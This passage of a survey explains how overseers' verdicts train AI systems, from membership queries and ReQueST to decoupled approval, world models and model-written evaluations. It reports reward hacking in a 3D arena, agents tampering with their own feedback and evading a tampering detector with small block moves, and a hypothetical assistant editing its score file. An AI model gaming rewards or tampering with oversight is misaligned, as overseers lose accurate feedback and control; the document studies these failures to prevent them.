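Two standards can apply to the program's final rule. The nonstrict criterion requires it to agree with the overseer's true rule everywhere except on the cases that got "I don't know", where any label will do. Angluin and colleagues justify this by arguing that if a person can't tell what the blur is, it doesn't matter how the program classifies it. The strict criterion requires the rule to be right on the "I don't know" cases too.

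The strict criterion needs another source of information. In this version, the program may also propose a complete rule, and someone either confirms it or returns a case that it gets wrong, possibly one that the overseer could not label before. With these counterexamples, programs can learn the same families of rules in polynomial time under both criteria. For the company, a counterexample might be a session that looked unclear until the customer complained. But the theory assumes that every wrong rule gets a correct counterexample, and a company can't count on a complaint for every mistake.

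Angluin and colleagues also defined the malicious membership query, where some answers are wrong. Wrong answers are at least as hard to handle as missing ones, because a program can replace each "I don't know" with an arbitrary label and treat it as a possible error. For one family of rules, the number of queries needed with wrong answers grows faster than any polynomial in the number needed with missing answers. This is a reason to include a "can't tell" option, since a form that requires a choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" can turn missing answers into wrong ones.

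Researchers have continued to study learning from answers that may be wrong, partly because of crowdsourcing. In DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani's *Optimal Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Faulty Oracles*, the learner sorts items into groups by asking whether two of them belong together, and some of the answers may be false. People may find it easier to compare two blurry images than to name one, but the paper is about the mathematics, not how people respond.

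### People who need several cases to make up their minds

"I don't know" may also be a temporary answer. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who sorts web pages by whether they are about basketball. Most pages are easy, but the person can't decide about one that sells basketball jerseys and skips it. After seeing several similar pages, the person settles on a policy for all basketball clothing and can then sort such pages without trouble.

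The example builds on experiments by Kulesza and others. People who sorted pages about travel, for instance, decided separately about photography, rental cars and medical tourism.

In the model of Huang and colleagues, the overseer at first can't label cases in one or more regions. Each new case from such a region has probability β of causing an "epiphany", after which the overseer labels the whole region correctly. Repeating a case gives no further chance of an epiphany. The learning program draws real cases and queries the overseer about those on which the remaining rules disagree. An "I don't know" rules out none of them. With one unclear region and no wrong answers, one term in the number of extra queries is at most (3/β)·ln(4/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For δ = 0.05, this limit is about 130 queries if one case in ten brings an epiphany, and about 1,300 if one in a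 hundred does.

Repetition can therefore be worthwhile when the cases differ and the overseer is still forming a view. Invented cases could help because a company that finds one unclear session in its logs can have ten variants written instead of waiting for them to occur. But the model assumes that the overseer arrives at the right policy. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people's answers depend on which cases they saw before and in what order. Someone who first sees ten variants in which an unrequested repair did no harm may settle on a more lenient policy than someone who first sees ten in which it broke something. A program that writes the variants therefore has some influence over the policy.

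### Staying close to real cases

Local queries change a real case in only a few places, which is meant to keep it recognisable. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* gives the example of a program that learns to make a diagnosis from patient records. A record invented from scratch might look like gibberish to a doctor, but a real record with one or two altered entries probably would not.

Suppose the verdict is "accept" whenever an odd number of certain features are present. Changing one feature of a real case then flips the verdict exactly when that feature is one of them, so testing each of the n features once reveals the whole rule. Learning the same rule from random examples is notoriously difficult once some labels are wrong.

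*Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) uses the same idea for rules that list several sufficient reasons. Suppose an overseer accepts a deletion if the developer asked for it and a backup exists, or if the file is temporary and no program is using it. The learning program takes a real deletion that the overseer accepted for the first reason only and changes one feature at a time. The verdict changes only when the request or the backup is removed, so those two features make up the reason. If both reasons applied, no single change would alter the verdict, so the method needs some real examples in which exactly one reason clearly applies. It then discards any candidate reason that makes a wrong prediction on a second set of real cases.

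An overseer can also supply this information directly. In an experiment for *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries*, users gave labels along with extra information that resembled answers to such one-change queries. If an overseer explains that a deletion was acceptable because of the request and the backup, the program does not have to check each feature separately.

With a few more changes per query, programs can learn more families. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* proves this for decision trees, among others, with a number of changes proportional to log n. The proofs rely on assumptions about real cases. For decision trees, the features must vary independently, and none may be almost always present or almost always absent.

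Local queries help much less without any assumption about how real cases are distributed. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* proves that they do not help a program learn finite automata, or general rules made of several sufficient reasons, even when each query can change n^0.99 of a real example's n features. With 1,000 features, that is about 933 changes, so a query could differ from every real example in most of its features and still be too local to help. Programs can learn automata efficiently with unrestricted queries, so for automata the restriction removes the whole benefit of inventing queries.

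Local queries also depend on what counts as a feature. For a black-and-white image with 784 pixels, log₂ n is about 10. Changing ten pixels of a written 5 usually produces a 5 with some specks on it. People can read it, but their answers would reveal little about the boundary between 5s and 7s. In a coding session, one feature might be who gave the order. Changing it could reverse the verdict, or make the session contradict itself if, for example, a later message still names the original person.

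Another repair is to invent a query and then show the overseer the most similar real case, as in *Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search*. If the pool of real cases contains nothing similar, though, labelling the substitute may not provide the information the invented query was meant to get. Later researchers used generative models to keep invented cases realistic, but a realistic case can still be ambiguous. A clearly written character halfway between a 5 and a 7 is no easier to label than a blurred one.

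### Whether a case that nobody can label matters

The nonstrict criterion treats unlabelled cases as unimportant. In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) defend a similar position by assuming that such cases do not occur. In their model, answers near the boundary may be wrong or "don't care", and real cases have zero probability of falling there. A program can then learn a rule made of two halfspaces even if those answers are wrong.

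The assumption is reasonable for double exposures of a 5 and a 7, since a machine that reads postcodes will not encounter them. But it will encounter hastily written characters that could be either digit. It still has to send the letter somewhere, and one of the two destinations is wrong even if nobody can tell which from the image. A real site might also contain a page like the jersey page.

Rarity is a weaker reason than impossibility for leaving a situation unjudged. Huang and colleagues show that a program can reach its target error ε without learning about an unclear region if that region holds no more than ε/2 of real cases. Suppose ε is 0.001, and one session in 2,000 contains an order to wipe a live database from someone who may lack the authority to give it. The program may then stop before any overseer has judged such an order. In a million sessions, the assistant would receive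 about 500 of them. Each would add at most one mistake to the error rate, the same as an unnecessary code comment, although a wiped database may be impossible to restore.

Unclear cases can also become more common after training. If people discover that the assistant behaves unpredictably when its user's authority is in doubt, some of them will create that doubt on purpose. An assumption about how often such cases occur would then be false, even if it was true of last year's logs.

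The overseer may be able to answer a different question about the same case. Someone who can't tell whether an order to wipe a database is legitimate may be quite sure that the assistant should ask for confirmation first. Angluin and colleagues mention a similar model by Frazier and others, in which the program has to learn the three categories "yes", "no" and "I don't know". An assistant that had learned the third category could pause in those cases and ask. Pausing can also do harm, for example if the order would have stopped an attack in progress, so the company still needs verdicts on when a pause is acceptable.

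## Learning a reward from imagined behaviour

The usual way to train an agent (a program that acts in some environment) on human feedback is to let it act and have a person score what it did. With this method, the agent has to do damage before it can learn to avoid it. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) mentions a mobile robot that drives into a ditch and an agent that sends an embarrassing email to its user's boss. An overseer likewise can't wait for the assistant to wipe a live database before deciding when it may do so.

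An agent can also learn from behaviour that never took place. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A program generates hypothetical courses of action, and a user labels them. The labels train a reward model before any agent acts on it. ReQueST applies membership query synthesis to behaviour, using a learned model of the environment to keep the invented behaviour understandable.

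### From recordings to a working agent

ReQueST breaks behaviour into transitions. A transition consists of a state of the environment, an action, and the state that follows. A series of transitions makes a trajectory, written τ. The method has these steps:

1. Record trajectories in the training environment without asking anyone for feedback.
2. Fit a model of the environment to the recordings. It estimates how likely each starting state is and what follows from each state and action, so it can generate new trajectories and give any trajectory a probability p(τ).
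3. Construct four query trajectories, one for each of four acquisition functions.
4. Have the user label every transition in them as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far and return to step 3, until the user is satisfied with what the queries show.
6. Deploy an agent that plans with both models. It compares imagined futures, takes the first action of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again from the new state.

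The reward model consists of four neural networks that each estimate the probabilities of the three labels. ReQueST averages the estimates, multiplies each probability by a fixed value for its label and adds the results. In one task, a good transition is worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. A transition that is 60% likely to be good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe has a predicted reward of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the agent will tend to avoid it even though it is probably good.

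For the coding assistant, the recordings would be logs of commands and their results. The environment model would predict what the terminal returns after each command. An overseer could then label an imagined deletion without anyone losing data.

Collecting the recordings can be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues used random actions, which can lead to unsafe states. They point out that the same environment model can serve many later tasks, so a developer runs this risk only once. Safe demonstrations and records of past failures could replace the random actions.

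### What to imagine

Each of the four acquisition functions, J(τ), looks for a different kind of trajectory:

- The first favours trajectories on which the four networks disagree, because a label there is likely to change the reward model.
- The second favours the highest predicted reward. Some of these trajectories will turn out to be bad, and the user's labels then correct the model before an agent can exploit its mistake, which is called reward hacking.
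- The third favours the lowest predicted reward. It adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.
- The fourth favours trajectories that differ from those the user has already labelled.

A navigation task shows how the different kinds of query work together. An agent moves around a square that contains a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The first demonstrations run from the lower left corner up and to the right, into the goal. The reward model predicts even higher reward further in that direction, so the first high-reward queries lie in the far corner, well past the goal. After the user labels them neutral, later high-reward queries cluster inside the goal. The low-reward queries end up inside the trap, and those chosen for disagreement cluster around the edges of the goal and the trap.

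Reddy and colleagues tested which functions mattered by removing one at a time. In a car-racing game, leaving out the low-reward queries did the most harm, because cars in the other data rarely left the road. On handwritten digits, the queries chosen for disagreement were useful throughout, while those chosen for novelty helped at first but later became repetitive. ReQueST also learned from fewer labels than a program that drew random trajectories from the same environment model, so part of its advantage came from choosing which trajectories to imagine.

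### How much realism to give up

A program that simply maximised J might produce trajectories that no person could interpret. ReQueST therefore maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

The second term penalises improbable trajectories, and λ sets how much realism the program gives up for information. With λ = 0.1, a trajectory that is a thousand times less probable than another must score about 0.69 higher on J to be chosen. With λ = 1, it must score about 6.9 higher. With λ = 0, probability doesn't count. At the other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, the program chooses only the starting point and the actions, and the environment model determines everything that follows, so every query is feasible according to that model.

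The best setting differed between tasks. A low λ was critical in navigation, an intermediate value worked best for digits, and feasible-only queries worked best in car racing.

These differences partly reflect how far each test departed from the training conditions. In car racing, the training and test conditions were the same. For digits, the training environment contained only the numerals 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, so useful queries had to go beyond what the training environment offered. ReQueST could generate a 3 because its environment model had already learned from unlabelled images of all ten numerals. Wang and Dughmi's learner similarly needs unlabelled cases from real use.

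We can learn little about the trade-off from the navigation result, because Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a sanity check and tried only λ = 0 and λ = ∞. Each query was a single jump from the agent's starting corner. A feasible jump could cover only about a hundredth of the square's width, so queries limited to feasible jumps could never reach the trap on the far side.

The sweep also does not measure the effect of confusing a person, because all the users were simulated. For digits, the "user" was a program that compared each image with labelled ones and always returned a numeral, so it could not fail as people did on Baum and Lang's blurs. In car racing, the objective produced incomprehensible trajectories even when λ was high, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real recorded state and restrict how the imagined states could develop. A probability penalty may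 therefore be too weak to keep queries readable, and the best λ would probably be higher for human users than for simulated ones.

### The trap that experience missed

ReQueST's most striking result comes from the navigation task. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, near the goal, but in the test it started in the upper right, with the trap in its way. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that used labels only for what an agent encountered in training. The agent sought high predicted rewards in one method and moved at random in the other.

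After training on imagined states, ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. The reward models trained on encountered behaviour recognised none of them, and their agents had a failure rate of 75% and never completed the task. ReQueST's agent completed it roughly 60% to 80% of the time, according to a chart by Leike and Reddy, even though its crash rate fell to zero.

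Reddy and colleagues built this test so that encountered data would miss the trap, and the simulated user knew exactly where the trap was. The result shows that a learner can learn about a danger without encountering it, but the test doesn't measure how often a company's logs will miss one.

When the test conditions matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the methods based on encountered behaviour, and sometimes did worse. If a company's logs resemble future use, a reward model may learn more per label from real cases than from imagined ones.

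Car racing was an exception, because ReQueST's agent did better even though training and test conditions were the same. It scored nearly 1,700, while the others stayed below 1,000. The methods based on encountered driving collected too few examples of cars leaving the road. So invented cases can also help when conditions stay the same, if failures are rare in the data.

### Human judges in a 3D world

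*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors in a simulated 3D arena. The agent saw the arena in first person and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to see and try as many things as possible without falling. Their 15,000 recordings were used to train the environment model, which then produced short clips of imagined behaviour. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve called a reward sketch, which rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when the agent came too close to the edge.

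The first 500 sketches were of clips with random actions. The other 200 were of clips that the program had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward. All 700 would fit within the coding company's budget of 1,000 verdicts, but the ten hours they took were only about 6% of the human work. Nearly all of the work went into exploring the arena so that the environment model could simulate it.

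Depending on the size of the arena, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning, in which the agent learned from its own falls. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. The only falls during ReQueST's training were the contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, the resulting agent was about as safe, so the environment model had not needed recordings of falls.

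ReQueST's agent was safer but collected fewer apples, averaging two of the three, while the standard agent collected all three. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell off in about half its attempts.

The form of the verdicts made a large difference. When contractors gave only the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the agent barely collected one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the labels contained very little information about the goal. A sketch also rewarded an agent for getting closer to an apple.

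The imagined clips were sometimes hard to judge because apples flickered in and out of view and long clips could become a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to draw zero if a clip was too blurry to understand, but zero was also the correct value when no apple was in view. The reward model therefore received the same label for both cases. A separate "I don't know" answer, like the one Angluin and colleagues used, would have distinguished them.

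### What the overseer still has to know

With ReQueST, an agent doesn't need to cause harm for the reward model to learn about it, but a person still has to recognise the harm. Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people can do this for current practical tasks, but doubtful for future systems, which might tamper with their own feedback in ways that people can't detect. The coding assistant's overseer could already fail to recognise harm. If the overseer misses a security flaw in an imagined change, they will label the change "good", and the reward model will learn to favour similar changes.

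People must also be able to show the program situations close to the dangerous ones. A robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so there may be no gradual approach to danger for people to record. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that dropping plastic cups instead could sometimes teach the environment model enough. For tasks such as helicopter aerobatics, only a few experts could collect the recordings safely, and ordinary exploration would miss the unusual manoeuvres.

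The experiment did not show that imagined behaviour can replace testing. Rahtz and colleagues could not check a finished agent inside the environment model because the model was too unreliable. They also chose some of the reward model's settings based on how well agents performed in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real application.

Reward hacking also persisted. Because the sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, an agent could earn a high reward by standing next to one forever. The researchers added a bonus that a program gave when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and soon afterwards fell to 0.1 or below, as it would when an apple disappeared. Some agents learned to collect this bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

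### Questions that a person can answer

A question can be unanswerable even when the clips are clear. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that show a person two possible movements and ask which is better. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast it should reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second could be right. A program that tries to rule out half the possibilities, as in bisection, would ask the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1, but few people could tell those speeds apart.

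Volume removal, the method behind such questions, has an even worse flaw. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options, because it favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, and nobody can predict a choice between identical options. In practice the search usually stops at some other question, but often one that is hard to answer.

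Their alternative subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the robot's. A question is worth

H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω).

Here ω stands for the person's preferences, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the preferences they might have. The difference is the expected information gain.

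In the plate example, suppose the person's reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from their favourite speed, and the usual reward-model formula gives the probability of each choice. The robot is equally unsure of the person's answer whether the choice is between 4.9 and 5.1 or between 2 and 8, so the first term is 1 bit in both cases. But a person whose favourite speed is 9 would choose 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time, and 8 over 2 more than 99% of the time. Averaged over all favourite speeds, the close comparison yields about 0.007 bits of information and the wide one about 0.76, roughly a hundred times as much.

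ReQueST's disagreement score has the same algebraic form, with its four networks in place of the possible preferences. If two networks give opposite labels a probability near 1, the score is high. If every network gives each label a 50% chance, the score is zero. The score therefore steers queries away from cases where all the networks predict even odds, but it can't identify clips that a person will find confusing unless the labels reflect that confusion.

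Bıyık and colleagues tested their information-gain method on 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of tossing objects into baskets, and on 12 people with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each of two methods, in random order and without knowing which method produced each one. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart. At the end of each simulation, they compared the movements that scored highest under the two learned rewards, and on average they preferred the one from information gain.

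A question can also be more of a burden than its answer is worth. If a developer can measure that burden on the same scale as information gain, the robot should stop asking once every remaining question's burden exceeds its expected information gain. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal for their method, because earlier answers can't make the remaining questions more informative on average. For the coding company, the burden could include the time an overseer needs to read a session.

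The method depends on how accurately it models the person's choices. It also treats all information about preferences as equally valuable, so it could select an easy question about comment style over a harder one about deleting databases. The company could give safety questions extra weight, but it would have to choose the weight itself.

A system can also invent cases first and then select among them, which is pool-based querying with an invented pool. To save computing time, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 questions from random actions and chose the best from that fixed collection.

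### Verdicts on actions not taken

Hypothetical questions can also protect the feedback from tampering. Suppose the coding assistant could edit the file that stores the overseer's scores. If it changed a low score to a high one, ordinary training would reinforce that edit, and the overseer might never notice it.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) addressed the problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* by separating what the agent does from what the overseer judges. At each step, the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the overseer judges how desirable the other would be, taking its long-term consequences into account. Training adjusts only the probability of the judged action.

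Suppose the agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or tamper, which the overseer rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. Under ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. Now suppose the overseer instead rates an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes, and the agent tampers half the time. The rating then averages 1 + 5 = 6 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering. Working stays 1 ahead however often the agent tampers, because tampering raises both averages equally.

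Uesato and colleagues proved that, on average, training then changes the policy exactly as it would with uncorrupted feedback. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the verdict on every action. They tested the method in a 3D environment where the distance between two movable blocks transmitted the feedback. An agent could collect apples or move the blocks to change its feedback.

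| Training method | Attempts with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training the agent on approval, before the two actions were separated. Such an agent optimises only for the next verdict, so it has no incentive to seek out chances to tamper later. It still tampered when it came across a chance, and separating the two actions reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that could gain nothing from it. When Uesato and colleagues instead used a trained tampering detector to penalise a standard agent, the agent learned to move the blocks in small steps that the detector often missed, and it tampered in 84% of attempts.

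The overseer in these experiments was a program that was not designed to discourage tampering. ReQueST, by contrast, can teach an agent to avoid tampering only if the user labels it as unsafe. Decoupled approval may therefore help with a kind of harm that people fail to recognise, though it gives the agent no reason to avoid tampering beyond the overseer's ratings.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about equal corruption is strong. The assistant might, for example, change only the stored verdicts on edits to the verdict file, which would make those edits look better than other actions. People may also find it harder to judge an action the agent did not take, because they have to imagine its consequences. The overseer would see a real project but have to work out what a command that never ran would have done to it.

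### Learned world models since 2025

An environment model that can generate whole sequences of events is now usually called a world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), an agent first learns from recorded behaviour and then improves by reinforcement learning entirely inside such a model. A learned reward model scores the imagined events. Training this way lets the agent practise far more than any person could watch, so errors in the reward model matter more.

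In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object that ReQueST keeps its user waiting while it repeatedly computes new queries and retrains. In their method, DROPJ, a person instead plays a car-racing game for a few minutes inside the learned world model and deliberately includes some unsafe driving. The program then cuts this imagined driving into clips, and a person compares pairs of them.

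The person also says whether each clip is safe. If only one is, the program records a strong preference for it. If both are safe, the person picks the better one and the program records a weaker preference. With Kazantzidis and colleagues' example weights, the weaker label sets a target probability of 75% for the preferred clip, which the reward model reaches by scoring that clip ln 3, or about 1.1, above the other. The strong label sets a target of 100%, which no finite gap can reach, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. If both clips are unsafe, the program treats them as equal, even if one is much worse. A fuller version ranks several kinds of danger, so that hitting another car can count as worse than driving on grass.

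In experiments with real users, letting a person create the imagined driving greatly reduced computing time compared with other strategies and sometimes improved the final agent. Preferences led to better driving than other kinds of feedback, and the safety reasons could make the driving safer, though this sometimes reduced performance. But a person who plays for a few minutes supplies only the dangers that come to mind. DROPJ also collects its cases before it has a reward model, so unlike ReQueST it doesn't search for behaviour that the finished reward model wrongly rates highly.

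Kazantzidis and colleagues used real people partly because they thought the labels could not be simulated. The game's scoring rule applies to the real game and can't properly score scenes from a learned simulator. If they are right, this casts some doubt on the simulated labels in ReQueST's car-racing test.

A world model can also be wrong about what is possible. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the model lets an agent pass through walls. A person asked which of two routes is better may choose the one through the wall because it is shorter, and the reward model then learns to favour a route that doesn't exist. The paper contrasts its approach with Sim-OPRL, a 2025 method that collects preferences on simulated behaviour but uses them only to learn a reward.

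RENEW corrects a world model using comparisons of which of two imagined events is more realistic. It focuses these comparisons on situations where several versions of the model disagree. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the situations were chosen uniformly. Learning a world model from comparisons alone took about a million of them to match learning from 1,000 recorded moves. A program that knew the true rules made all the comparisons, so these results don't show how well people would do.

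The coding company could run into the same problem. In an imagined session, the assistant might delete a database table and still read data from it a few steps later. An overseer who sees no damage might accept the deletion. If the overseer first asked whether the session could really happen, they would catch this mistake before their verdict reached the reward model.

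## Language models that write the questions

When Baum and Lang's program invented a bad question, the person looking at the blur could see that something was wrong. Language models write fluently, so an overseer can nearly always read an invented case and give a verdict, but any faults are harder to notice. Suppose a model writes a case in which a contractor asks the coding assistant to delete an old customer table before an audit, and the assistant does so. The case leaves out whether a backup exists and whether the contractor may give such an order. One overseer accepts the deletion, assuming there is a backup, while another rejects it, assuming there is none. The company then records a disagreement about deletions, although the two overseers judged different situations.

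A well-written case can also rest on an implausible premise, such as an assistant wiping a database it has no access to. A thousand cases may repeat a few dozen ideas in different words. The wording may favour one answer, as when every contractor in the set sounds dishonest. An overseer who reads one case at a time can't notice the repetition and may well miss the slant.

### Changing words in real sentences

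Zarecki and Markovitch (2018), in *Textual Membership Queries*, found a way to keep invented sentences readable without a large language model. Text classifiers often represented a sentence as a list of its words without their order, so "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" looked the same. A learning program could work out which list would be most informative, but it had no way to turn the list into a sentence, and many lists match no sentence at all. Zarecki and Markovitch's program edited sentences instead:

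1. Start with ten labelled sentences and pick one.
2. For each verb, noun and adjective in it, find the ten words closest in meaning and use. Discard replacements that break the sentence's grammatical structure.
3. Make the replacement that leaves the current classifier least certain of the label, and repeat this about four times.
4. Collect 20 such sentences, request labels for the five most uncertain, and retrain.

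They tested the program on five collections of sentences, three of them about whether an opinion is positive or negative. It did significantly better than a method that only swapped in synonyms. On some collections it did nearly as well as a program that got labels for additional real sentences. The edits often reversed the correct label, as can happen when changing one word turns praise into criticism. These edited sentences show the classifier which word made the difference, much as one-change local queries do.

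Classifiers, not people, labelled these sentences. The classifiers were trained on the full collections and had accuracies between 86% and 95%. A classifier gives a label even to a nonsensical sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could have labelled them.

### A model that interviews one person

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write queries from scratch and put them to people. Their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), uses a short conversation to learn one person's preferences. In the first of three versions, GPT-4 invents cases for the person to label, such as an article about fusion cuisine that the person might like to read. In the second it writes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health, and in the third it writes open-ended questions, for instance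 about hobbies. Only the first version is membership query synthesis, because the questions in the other two are about the person's rule and present no case to label.

In GATE, GPT-4 receives the conversation so far and an instruction to write the question or edge case that will reveal the most beyond what the person has already covered. This instruction serves as the acquisition function, in place of a formula for how informative a query is. People could answer in their own words, so they sometimes gave more than a label. When asked about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family, one participant had no problem with it but added that stealing to get back at the corporation would be wrong, which gave a verdict on a second case that the question had not covered.

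The experiment covered three subjects: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings look like valid email addresses. Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes with one method and then judged a set of test cases. GPT-4 received the participant's answers from the session and estimated the probability of a "yes" on each test case. Li and colleagues measured how much the session raised the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual judgments. They tracked this gain minute by minute, so information that came early counted for more.

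| Method | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling random articles from a pool | 30 people | – | – |
| Labelling articles selected from the pool | 31 | – | – |
| Writing a description of one's preferences | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Labelling generated cases | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Answering generated yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Answering generated open-ended questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

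The selection program sorted the pool of 160,000 news articles into 15 clusters of similar articles and took one from each cluster in turn, for variety rather than to find cases near the decision boundary. In preliminary tests with simulated users, choosing articles by uncertainty instead made no significant difference.

For articles, GATE predicted people's answers significantly better than either kind of labelling from the pool, most clearly with open-ended questions. In most combinations of version and subject, GATE also did better than the descriptions people wrote themselves. The yes-or-no questions beat those descriptions on all three subjects, but there were too few participants to establish this for stealing bread. Every version of GATE significantly improved on no interaction for articles and bread, but only the generated cases did for email addresses.

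### How far the result reaches

Li and colleagues compared invented cases with selected ones only for articles, because they had no ready pool of cases for the other two subjects. That comparison has about 30 people per method, but it used real test articles from popular newspapers and magazines. For bread and email addresses, they wrote the test cases themselves, so those results show that answers to invented questions can predict verdicts on other invented cases, but not how well they would predict verdicts on encountered ones.

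Even for articles, some of the advantage may come from asking general questions rather than from inventing cases. A person who mentions avoiding politics reveals in one answer their likely verdict on thousands of articles, which would otherwise take many labels to convey. A company could ask its overseers such questions and still take all its cases from logs.

The scores may also be somewhat too high because participants could look back at their earlier conversation while they judged the test cases. The instructions told them to follow their intuition where it conflicted with the conversation, but Li and colleagues could not check whether they did.

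There is better evidence that written descriptions are weak. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in ".edu". On average, people rated how fully they had covered their preferences about articles at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. People also generally found labeling cases or answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a description. An overseer who writes a deletion policy from memory will probably leave gaps too, and a few concrete cases could expose them in minutes.

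### Questions written to test a model

Language models also write questions for other models to answer. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published 24,500 multiple-choice questions about tendencies such as seeking power or wealth, in 16 categories. People wrote about a third of them. Models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked. The answer key provides the verdict by marking which option counts as power-seeking.

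*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, from a 2024 research training programme, compares models' scores on human-written and model-written questions. The scores differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, though they should be about the same if both sets measure the same tendency. In the category with the largest gap, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so a developer could have judged the same model cautious or dangerous depending on which set they used.

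Several faults might explain such gaps. Some answer options included a hint about which one to pick, and one was marked "DON'T PICK THIS". Some questions appeared more than ten times. In the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories, whole answer keys were reversed. Reversing a key turns a rate of 12% into 88%, so if this affected only one of the two sets, it could account for much of the gap in those categories. The two sets also differed in subject matter. When the researchers had a newer model write fresh questions on the topics people had chosen, the gap shrank to two or three points.

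The questions people wrote were not a reliable standard either. A model judge rated their quality 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the model-written questions. Because models tend to rate their own text too highly, the researchers used a judge from a different model family than the model that wrote the questions. They also spot-checked the judge's scores.

Another of their checks doesn't need a trusted set of questions. They told a model to answer each question in the most power-seeking way it could, and then in the least. If a question gets the same answer both times, it may be unclear, have the wrong answer key, or trigger a refusal. Many of the questions that failed this check also confused the researchers. Anthropic has since released Bloom, which generates evaluations automatically, and has published Bloom results for four behaviours on 16 models.

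### Disagreement as a way to find unclear rules

Some developers publish a specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used invented cases to find where such a document is unclear or contradicts itself. They started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Claude, so the raw material came from encountered cases. The procedure was as follows:

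1. Draw 150,000 random pairs of values, such as carrying out a task as instructed and doing what is best for the business.
2. Have a language model write a user request that forces a choice between the two. In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board that promises a 50% saving from a move to the cloud, without caveats.
3. Write two more versions of each request, in which the user already leans towards one value or the other.
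4. Collect responses from 12 models.
5. Score each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favours each value.

After Zhang and colleagues removed refusals and incomplete texts, more than 410,000 requests remained. They ranked these by disagreement, which they measured by taking the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and using the larger one. The standard deviation is about 2.9 if three of five models score 6 and two score 0, and zero if all five score 3. Zhang and colleagues kept requests with a disagreement score of at least 1.5. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest score, so for each of these requests, at least two models' scores differ by three or more points on at least one of the values.

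This method selects questions by disagreement, much as Freund and colleagues' program did, but it compares the answers of several finished models instead of two candidate rules. OpenAI trains its models to follow a single specification, so when five of them disagree, the specification may have left the choice open.

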